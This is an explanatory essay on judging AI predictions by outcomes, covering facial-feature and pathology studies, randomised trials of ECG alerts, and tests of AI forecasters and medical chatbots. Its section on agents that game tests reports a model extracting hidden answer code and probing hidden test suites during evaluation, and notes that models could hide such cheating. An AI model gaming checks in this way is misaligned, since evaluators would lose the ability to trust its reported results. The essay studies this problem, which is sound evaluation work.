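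The researchers then trained a new network on defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and used it to make new pairs. About 22% of the descriptions now mentioned how wide or full the face was, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced". Separate groups of 343 people rated real mugshots for each feature. Judges jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often.

| Predictor | Share of variation in the network's score | Share of variation in judges' decisions |
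|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both new features | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Sex, age, race, skin tone and four traits from earlier psychology research | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| All of these, plus people's guesses about the judge | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| The network's score | – | 3.3% |

Sex alone accounts for most of the 22.0%, because the network gives men higher scores. All the named features together leave 73% of the variation in the score unexplained, but some of that is probably noise unrelated to the judges' decisions. The named features predict those decisions with an R² about two-thirds as high as the network's.

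Noise in the ratings isn't the main reason the new features account for so little. Two people's grooming ratings of the same face correlated at only 0.14, but each held-out face had about 11 ratings. The reliability of their average is 11 × 0.14 / (1 + 10 × 0.14), or 0.64. Perfectly reliable ratings would raise grooming's share of the score from 2.5% to about 4%.

The features also seem to have been new to people who work in the courts. When the researchers asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, the staff mentioned nothing about appearance except race. Their guesses from real mugshots and the network's predictions each had an R² of 1.7% for the judges' decisions, and combining the two gave 3.4%. The staff and the network were therefore using largely different information, although the comparison covers only 360 guesses.

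By law, judges are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again. Released defendants with higher scores were rearrested more often, but the relationship was only about half as strong as it would be if judges responded to faces purely as a guide to that risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making mistakes. They acknowledge that nobody can observe rearrests among jailed defendants, and that appearance may also influence whom the police arrest.

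To test whether the two features could affect a decision by themselves, the researchers altered artificial faces at random and paired them with random criminal records. Participants playing the judge chose jail more often for the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. That supports a causal effect, but the participants weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

### Tumour cells next to fat

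*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar approach to a model trained on outcomes. The network was developed on microscope slides from 3,652 cases at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. It predicted how long patients would go without dying of the cancer, as determined from cause-of-death codes in their records. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 on 1,239 held-out cases and 0.69 on 738 more recent ones. Predictions from nine standard facts, such as age and spread to the lymph nodes, had an AUC of about 0.68 in both groups. Adding the network's score raised the AUC to 0.73 and 0.72.

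The standard facts accounted for only 18% of the variation in the score. To explain more of it, the researchers used another network, which measures how similar images look, to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups. They then measured how much of each group a patient's slides contained. The 200 groups accounted for 73% of the variation in the score in the first test set and 80% in the second. Ten of the groups accounted for 57% and 61%, and three pathologists described what those ten showed.

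The group most strongly linked to high risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The amount of this tumour-adipose feature predicted survival nearly as well as the whole network, with an AUC of 0.66 in the first test set and 0.68 in the second. A computer measured the feature for these AUCs, but people can learn to recognize it too. Annotators did so with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, a later validation study confirmed that pathologists could learn it.

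Other researchers had found almost the same feature without a network. In 2021, the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues' study, they introduced SARIFA, a marker for tumour cells that touch fat cells with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. A colorectal tumour counts as positive if a pathologist finds at least five such cells. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two features. Wulczyn was one of its authors, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

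*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that the two features overlap substantially and that tumour contact with fat predicts worse outcomes. Every study it included was retrospective. The overlap is good evidence that the feature is real, but it weakens any claim that the network detected something pathologists couldn't have found.

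Much of what such networks detect is also familiar. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, found that networks' risk scores rose with known warning signs, such as spread to the lymph nodes and dead tissue in the tumour, and with contact between tumour and fat.

Describing the groups can also expose a possible shortcut. One of Wulczyn and colleagues' ten groups consisted of out-of-focus patches, and patients with more of them had lower risk scores in the first test set. Blur comes from the slide or scanner rather than the disease. The link may be harmless, because these patches mostly showed less aggressive tumour. It also wasn't statistically significant in the second test set. But once pathologists have described the group, other researchers know to check it.

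### Chess concepts that grandmasters can learn

People can sometimes learn from a model without putting the lesson into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess from the results of its own games. After studying positions that illustrated these concepts, four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions. Solving a position is stronger evidence of learning than admiring an unusual move, such as AlphaGo's move 37, because the player has to work out what to do.

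Four players is a small sample, and practice alone might improve their scores. If the right answer is the move AlphaZero prefers, a higher score shows that the grandmasters agree with AlphaZero more often, not that they play better. Researchers could easily test whether they play better by having players finish chess games from similar positions and seeing whether those who had studied the concepts win more often.

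### When the name is wrong or explains too little

People may name a plausible feature that the model doesn't use. If ratings of that feature are unrelated to the score, the last step of the procedure reveals the mistake. The mistake is harder to catch when the named feature tends to occur together with the one the model uses. In the mugshot study, the participants' most common words included "shaved", "moustache" and "scruffy". Suppose the network responded only to facial hair. If clean-shaven people also tended to look tidier in other ways, ratings of grooming would still predict the score. To separate the two explanations, researchers could create faces that differ in tidiness but not in facial hair, and check whether the score changes.

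Sorting images into groups has a similar weakness. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* warns that one group may mix several features, so no precise definition fits every patch. In that study, the group most strongly linked to spread showed fat and inflammatory cells, with only occasional tumour cells. A pathologist might call both this group and the feature from Wulczyn and colleagues "tumour near fat", although the group is mainly inflamed fat and SARIFA must have no inflammation between the tumour and the fat.

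A correct name can also mislead people who take it for a full explanation. The two new facial features account for 6% of the variation in the network's score. Among defendants with the same ratings on both features, the score's standard deviation would still be about 97% of its usual size (the square root of 0.94). Someone who checked an individual prediction against those ratings would learn almost nothing about whether it was right.

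Repeating the procedure can add features, but with diminishing returns. In the first cancer test set, ten groups accounted for 57% of the variation in the score, and the other 190 added only 16 percentage points. No pathologist could keep 200 features in mind while reading a slide. The method is also limited to features that people can describe and, when researchers use artificial examples, that the second network can draw.

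### Does a useful signal need an explanation?

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that people need to understand a pattern before they can apply it elsewhere. Researchers who know only that judges jail one set of defendants more often than another can't say anything about a different court. But if they know skin colour affects the decision, they can ask whether it also affects whom the police stop, and whether that effect is weaker at night, when officers can't see skin colour as well. An explanation can also reveal a dangerous error. The pneumonia researchers rejected their most accurate network partly because they couldn't check it for other patterns like the one for asthma.

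Others think evidence from outcomes can be enough. Obermeyer told Scientific American that with his team's ECG model, "you don't have to believe the AI at all", because doctors can use it just to choose whom to test further. If doctors give a high-scoring patient a wearable heart monitor, it can detect a dangerous rhythm whether or not anyone understands the score. Requiring an explanation can also make predictions worse. According to lecture slides from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, algorithms predict behaviour better than the best economic theories in many areas, including how people choose between risky options.

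Outcome evidence is necessary in either case, because a convincing explanation can be wrong. The tumour-adipose feature deserves attention because it predicted survival, not because a tumour growing into fat sounds dangerous. But outcomes collected at one hospital show only how a score performed there. An explanation helps doctors judge which changes might affect its performance. A score that depends on tumour cells touching fat should still work after a hospital buys a new scanner, while one that depends on image blur might not.

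The hospital could instead test the score on its own patients, which would make the explanation less important. This is practical when outcomes are known quickly, but a test of five-year cancer survival takes at least five years unless the hospital has kept suitable slides and records from past patients. Some decisions also require an explanation, however well the model performs in tests. Even if the knee model predicted pain perfectly, a surgeon would still need to know what to repair.

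## Randomised trials of acting on the predictions

A doctor can act on a prediction without an explanation, but a correct prediction of death may not identify anything the doctor can change. The sudden-death study could only estimate the benefit of defibrillators from observational data, because doctors had chosen who got one. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly select which patients' doctors see the model's output, then compare the two groups' outcomes.

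### High risk and avoidable risk

Let U be a patient's risk of death under usual care, and W the risk if the doctor receives a warning. The benefit of the warning is

benefit = U − W.

A model trained on past deaths estimates something close to U but learns nothing about W. Its estimate differs from U because past treatment lowered some patients' recorded risk, as it did for people with both asthma and pneumonia.

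Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has a 60% risk of death, which a warning would lower to 59%. Another patient has an undetected rhythm disorder and a 10% risk, which a warning would lower to 4%. A model that ranks patients by risk of death puts the cancer patient first, although a warning would lower the other patient's risk by six percentage points instead of one. The model's AUC for deaths under usual care would be the same even if acting on its warnings helped nobody.

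A warning can save a life only if the doctor notices it, does something different because of it, and chooses something that works. Trials have found that doctors sometimes noticed a warning but did not act differently, even when the forecasts were good.

### The Taiwanese alert trial

In *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, Lin, Lin and Liu describe a trial of 15,965 emergency patients and inpatients in Taiwan, treated by 39 physicians. The researchers randomised individual patients, so one doctor could have patients in both groups. A network trained to predict death scored every patient's ECG. Scores at or above the 95th percentile counted as high-risk, according to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*.

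In the alert group, doctors could read the network's report in the patient's record, and a high-risk result also triggered a text message within minutes. Chin Lin, the lead researcher, told the American Heart Association's news service that the team had asked doctors to take these alerts seriously and decide on the best care themselves (Merschel (2023), in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*). The network also scored ECGs in the control group, but those patients' doctors didn't see the results until the trial was over. This let the researchers compare high-risk patients whose doctors were alerted with those whose doctors weren't.

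| | Alerts | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 8,001 | 7,964 | |
| Died within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Flagged patients | 709 | 688 | |
| Flagged patients who died within 90 days | 16.0% | 23.0% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Flagged patients who died of heart disease | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

The interval for all patients nearly reaches 1, so the overall result alone would be fairly weak evidence. It is more convincing because most of the difference in deaths was among flagged patients. Applying the percentages to the group sizes gives about 54 fewer deaths in the alert group, with flagged patients accounting for about 45 of that difference. Death rates among the other patients were almost equal, at roughly 2.4% and 2.5%.

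The control group also provides a clean test of the forecast, because nobody acted on it there. Flagged patients in that group died at about nine times the rate of unflagged patients. The ratio was under seven in the alert group, so the network looks less accurate where doctors used its forecast to help patients.

In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol points out that the trial's effect amounts to seven fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients, or one death prevented for every 14 alerts about them. He ranks this with the most effective medical treatments. Such a large effect from a text message needs replication. The figures for heart disease are especially fragile because they are based on one or two deaths in one group and 16 or 17 in the other. Several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating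 Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found no other trial among those it covered that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

### Why fewer patients died

Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, more heart ultrasounds and more blood tests for electrolytes (salts such as potassium that affect the heartbeat). This care could plausibly prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms. But heart disease accounted for only 2.2 points of the 7.0 percentage point fall in deaths. If the recorded causes are right, about two-thirds of the prevented deaths would have been from other causes.

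That fits the explanation from Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who wasn't involved in the trial. He told Merschel that the benefit might come less from the predictions than from doctors spending more time with some patients and testing them more. The published report, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, also leaves the precise mechanism open.

Lin thinks the alerts helped most when patients showed less obvious signs of illness, because doctors would have given intensive care to patients with obvious signs anyway. If so, the alerts drew doctors' attention to patients they would otherwise have overlooked. Topol reports that the effect was similar in size across all the trial's subgroups, which does not obviously support Lin's explanation, but those subgroups may not have separated patients by how obvious their illness was.

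Treating both groups in the same hospitals could also have biased the result in either direction. If intensive care beds were scarce, an alert might have led doctors to give a bed to a flagged patient in the alert group instead of a control patient. Any death this caused in the control group would then count in favour of the alerts, as would the life saved. Doctors might also have learned from the alerts to watch their control patients more closely, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

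### Accurate forecasts that changed nothing

A Dutch trial shows that a good forecast can make little difference. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that researchers randomised 1,303 patients at an emergency department in Maastricht to standard care with or without a score called RISKINDEX. The score uses age, sex and routine laboratory results to predict death within 31 days.

RISKINDEX had an AUC of 0.84. Clinicians' intuitions, measured by questions about concern, severity and surprise, had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76. Unlike the physicians in the sepsis study, these clinicians were treating the patients. Yet seeing the score led them to change the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. In each group, 45 people died.

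Those deaths are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval from the counts runs from about 31% fewer deaths with the score to 52% more. But the score changed only one treatment plan, so it had almost no way to affect who lived. Doctors saw it only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, and about half the time it matched what they expected. When it didn't, they evidently saw no reason to change the plan.

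An earlier American trial also failed to improve care. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) tested an alert that showed clinicians a patient's estimated risk of dying within a year while they were entering orders. Clinicians referred high-risk patients to palliative care more often than other patients, but AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that they did so equally with and without the alert. The researchers concluded that information alone had "limited utility", though they thought it might have helped a group of patients too small for the trial to detect. Ahmad, the principal investigator, acknowledged to The Hospitalist that many clinicians may have paid little or no attention to the alerts.

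Several differences could explain why the Taiwanese alerts worked and these didn't. The Taiwanese doctors received text messages about a minority of patients and were asked to take the messages seriously. The American alert covered patients already in hospital with acute heart failure, whose doctors probably already knew how ill they were. A one-year risk also gives a doctor less reason to act today. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each one matters.

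### Alerts that lead to a specific test

The network in the EAGLE trial had learned to recognise ECGs of people with a low ejection fraction, which is treatable but often undiagnosed. Its training labels came from ultrasound measurements, which an ECG doesn't contain. Doctors knew they could check any warning by ordering an ultrasound.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports a trial of 22,641 adults with no previous heart failure. The researchers randomised 120 primary care teams rather than individual patients, which made the alerts less likely to affect care in the control group. When the AI flagged a patient, clinicians in the intervention group received an email suggesting an ultrasound. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that they received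 reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why not.

| | Alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Ultrasound, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Ultrasound, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% |

Among flagged patients, the alerts led to 11.5 more ultrasounds and 5.0 more diagnoses per 100 people. If every diagnosis followed an ultrasound, about 43% of the extra ultrasounds found a low ejection fraction, compared with 38% of those that doctors in the control group ordered for flagged patients. The patients whom doctors scanned only because of an alert were apparently about as likely to have a weak heart as those they would have scanned anyway. The 43% is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences. Still, ordering the same number of extra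 ultrasounds without the predictions would probably have found far fewer cases, since only about 9% of all ultrasounds in the control group led to a diagnosis.

EAGLE is therefore better evidence than the Taiwanese trial that a network detected something doctors had missed, but it doesn't show that anyone lived longer. Half the flagged patients in the alert group had no ultrasound despite the emails.

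Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a similar alert on hospital inpatients in Taiwan. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence may assist in early detection of decreased ejection fraction* reports new diagnoses in 13.0% of flagged patients with alerts and 8.9% without. Doctors in this trial's alert group ordered no more ultrasounds overall, but the ultrasounds of flagged patients found a low ejection fraction more often (34.2% compared with 20.2%). Randomisation should have made weak hearts equally common among flagged patients in both groups, so doctors must have chosen better which flagged patients to scan when they had alerts. Doctors in the alert group also consulted cardiologists about flagged patients more often (29.3% compared with 23.5%), which may partly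 explain the better choices.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither trial was designed to show a benefit to patients' health. A later trial, described in Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, also measures new diagnoses.

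### A lifesaving model of nurses' worry

In a trial, acting on a model's predictions can reduce deaths even if the model uses no information that hospital staff lack. CONCERN is a warning system that estimates every hour whether a patient is getting worse. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that it relies on how often and when nurses assess the patient. Nurses check more often on patients they are worried about, and CONCERN deliberately uses this process signal to alert the rest of the team to their worry.

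The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The American Medical Informatics Association reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death, slightly less than the raw percentages would give, and hospital stays more than half a day shorter.

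This is a large benefit, but it isn't proof that a computer detects disease that nurses miss. The same caution applies to the Taiwanese trial, which is good evidence that the whole package (network, text message, instructions to doctors and available intensive care) was better than usual care. It doesn't show that the network was better than a doctor at recognising who was in danger, because doctors in the control group got no comparable prompt about any patient.

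### A control arm with alerts of its own

To separate the effect of the network's information from the effect of an alert, researchers would need a control group whose doctors get the same number of alerts, with the same wording, about patients chosen without the network. Random patients would be a poor choice. Suppose each group has 10,000 patients, of whom 430 would die without alerts, and doctors get alerts for 900 patients in each group. Suppose also that closer attention prevents 30% of deaths among patients who receive it.

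| Patients the alerts are about | Would die without an alert | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 900 chosen at random | 39 | 12 |
| The 900 whom doctors worry about most | 180 | 54 |
| The 900 whom the network flags | 207 | 62 |

The network prevents 50 more deaths than random alerts, but only 8 more than a list the doctors could have written. A trial against random alerts would therefore make almost any model that recognises visibly ill people look valuable. A fairer trial would compare the network with the doctors' list, or with a list from a simple score based on age and vital signs. The doctors' list might prevent fewer deaths than shown in the table, because those patients already get extra care.

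A difference of 8 deaths in 10,000 patients would be very hard to detect. A more efficient trial would focus on the patients about whom the doctors and the network disagree. Doctors would first record how worried they were about each patient, as the Maastricht clinicians did. Researchers would then send alerts for a random half of the patients whom the network flagged but the doctors weren't worried about. If fewer patients died in that half, extra attention to visibly ill patients couldn't be the reason. Extra attention might still have saved them, but the network's alerts would have prompted it.

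If 12% of these patients would die without an alert and 8.4% with one, the trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the network flagged about 9% of patients, as it did in Taiwan, and doctors were already worried about half of those flagged, the researchers would have to screen about 50,000 patients. That is three times as many as in the Taiwanese trial, but fewer than in CONCERN.

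## Outcome scoring of general AI systems: forecasts, agents and medical assistants

The networks in these trials each produced one kind of prediction. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can forecast an election, write software or advise a patient, and experts often struggle to grade the result. Whether outcomes can replace the experts' grades depends on the task. Forecasting is the simplest case, because the event either happens or doesn't.

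### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Maria and Tom forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happen. Maria gives each event a 90% chance. She scores 0.01 on each of the seven and 0.81 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.25. Tom gives each event a 70% chance and averages 0.21. Both considered each event likely, but Maria's overconfidence gave her the same average as someone who answered 50% every time.

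If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is zero when the forecast equals the true chance, so forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The first term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance, so a low score may just mean the questions were easy.

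### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 their Brier score (lower is better) on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the gap had apparently closed. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI (P = 0.41).

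However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound.

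The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score in each season. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
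|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Either team could still be moderately better, because the 95% confidence interval for the summer result (calculated from P = 0.935) extends about 6 points either side of the estimate. But the bots have clearly improved since 2025. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

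Four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The Pro team had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup rewards entrants whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasters, compares recent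 tournaments to exhibition matches.

### Adding information to the market price

On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters see the price from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a probability of about 36%. A system could therefore get a good Brier score by copying the price, just as a medical model could predict pain by working out the radiologist's grade.

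In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the accuracy of 527 entries with that of the market price. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and no entry was demonstrably more accurate than the price after a correction for the number of entries tested. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its 100-point index without seeing the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. When they were shown the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it unchanged.

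Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating the market. Their average squared errors were 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market price's, and both differences are significant without the correction. Dominus considers uncorrected tests fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

A preprint from Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), measures how much information forecasts add to the market price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading language models added almost nothing, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of their forecasts was available. Equal Brier scores therefore don't show that the models add as much information to the market price as superforecasters do.

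Betting profits are another test of whether a forecaster knows more than the market. Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio, but one company's profit over a few months could easily be luck.

### Leaked answers and long waits

Developers can test a forecasting model much faster on questions whose answers are already known, but the model may have read the answers during training or may find them with a search engine. Suppose a model with a Brier score of 0.101 finds the answers to a fifth of the questions, scoring a perfect 0 on them. If those questions are otherwise typical, its average falls to 0.8 × 0.101, or 0.081, which was the superforecasters' score in October 2025.

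Limiting a search to pages from before a certain date doesn't reliably keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions. Later information often got through, for instance in updates to old pages, and substantially inflated measured forecasting skill.

The order of search results can reveal information about later events, even if the pages themselves haven't changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020. The ranking seemed to reflect the importance the date gained only after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

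*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three defences to a date filter. A language model rejects pages that reveal later events, the forecaster's data tools stop at the same date, and the system blocks the websites used to resolve the questions. Some leaks could remain because agencies often revise official statistics after publication, so a figure for an old date may be one that nobody had at the time. The safest approach is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as Metaculus does.

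A forecast can't be scored until its outcome is known, and the forecasts that many institutions need most take the longest to score. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and success over that period may not carry over to ten-year forecasts, where small errors about how the world works have more time to accumulate.

Some forecasting questions never get a usable answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses forecasts of a policy's effects, such as how defunding the police would affect crime. Researchers can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but not both. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on. This would show whether models can predict the effects of decisions in the game, but not whether they can do so outside it.

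Outcomes can also be less informative when they are correlated. Human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten. If one surprise makes 50 predictions about AI wrong at once, those 50 failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

### Agents that game the test

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Researchers can often score it by whether it completed the task, without judging how it did so. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises the results as a time horizon. This is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

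In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests that would score its work. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

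| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The way cheating is counted on a few tasks can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose that on ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours, an agent solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four tasks are left out. Its time horizon is then below, above or exactly 16 hours, respectively. METR doesn't consider any of its own three figures a robust measurement.

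A test result is informative only if bad work usually fails. Suppose half of 100 programs work, and all of those pass. If 5 of the 50 faulty programs also pass, a program that passes has a 91% chance of working (50 out of 55). If agents learn to make 40 of the faulty programs pass, that chance drops to 56% (50 out of 90), even though the pass rate rises from 55% to 90%. Training an agent on the same test makes this problem worse, because the training rewards cheating as much as honest work.

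Games have less of this problem because their rules define winning. The adversary that beat KataGo by exploiting the scoring rules did win under those rules. But the purpose of a software task is a working program, and the hidden tests measure that only indirectly.

METR therefore had to decide which strategies the task allowed, which brought human judgment back into an outcome test. If a model hides its cheating well enough, the evaluators will count the result as a success. A drop in detected cheating could mean models cheat less or have become better at hiding it. METR warns that it would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour.

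METR instead judged the model's capability from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI, and concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Medical assistants: rubrics and patients

Many tests of medical chatbots don't use outcomes. In OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and another language model checks which criteria a reply meets. Suppose a user describes a severe headache that came on within seconds, a possible sign of bleeding in the brain. The physicians might give 10 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about a stiff neck. A reply that advises emergency care but doesn't ask about a stiff neck would get 10 points out of 13.

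Such a rubric gives a result within minutes and can cover emergencies too rare to study in a clinic. It also doesn't penalise sensible advice about a headache that turned out to be harmless. But a reply that correctly identifies a disease the physicians didn't think of may get no points, so the agreement ceiling still applies.

Rubrics are least reliable where physicians disagree. Elangovan and colleagues model an expert's answers as flips of a biased coin, with a fixed probability of matching the majority on each case. If that probability is 60%, the expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 out of 100 cases. If it is 90%, the chance is about 99%. A model can therefore match a doctor's score on disputed cases even if it is much worse than the doctor. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for high- and low-agreement cases. Their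 medical data come from chest X-rays and mammograms, but physicians can also disagree about what a chatbot should say.

A rubric also measures only the reply, not what happens afterwards. The RISKINDEX trial showed that even accurate information can have almost no effect. Patients may misunderstand a chatbot's advice, leave out a symptom or decide not to go to hospital.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared real patient visits with and without an AI assistant that could warn clinicians of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed the records judged that clinicians with the assistant made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Patients' own reports of whether they had recovered showed no statistically significant difference, so it remains unclear whether the assistant improved outcomes.

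The assistant may still have helped. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. If 4% would still be ill at follow-up without the assistant and 3.6% with it, a trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Error rates can show an effect with fewer patients, but only if the reviewers are right about what counts as an error and those errors affect patients' health.

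### Checking answers against each other

When no outcome is available, researchers can check whether a model's answers contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a way to find mistakes in systems that may be better than any human judge, and tested it on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. For example, a chess program should give a position and its mirror image the same chance of winning if castling is no longer possible. If it gives 70% and 40%, researchers can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without knowing which.

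The same method works for events decades away. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a disease will be curable by 2050, but a 60% chance if governments double research spending and a 50% chance if they don't. However likely governments are to double spending, the overall chance must lie between 50% and 60%, so the three forecasts can't all be right.

Some of the same researchers later measured such contradictions by how much a bettor could earn from them. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening, a bettor could sell the model a $1 bet on each outcome for $1.15 in total and pay out only $1, earning 15 cents whatever happens. Among the language models they tested, those with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. This suggests that consistency can give an early indication of accuracy, at least for forecasters like those in the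 study.

AI forecasters now usually give probabilities that add up to 100%, according to Telling the Future, though they still sometimes misapply probability. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, like the one about research spending, than on ordinary ones.

A model that contradicts itself has made a mistake, but consistent answers can also be wrong. For example, a model that expected every incumbent to win re-election could be perfectly consistent and still wrong about most elections. Developers could also add a final step that makes the answers agree without making them more accurate.

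### Experts who can only rule answers out

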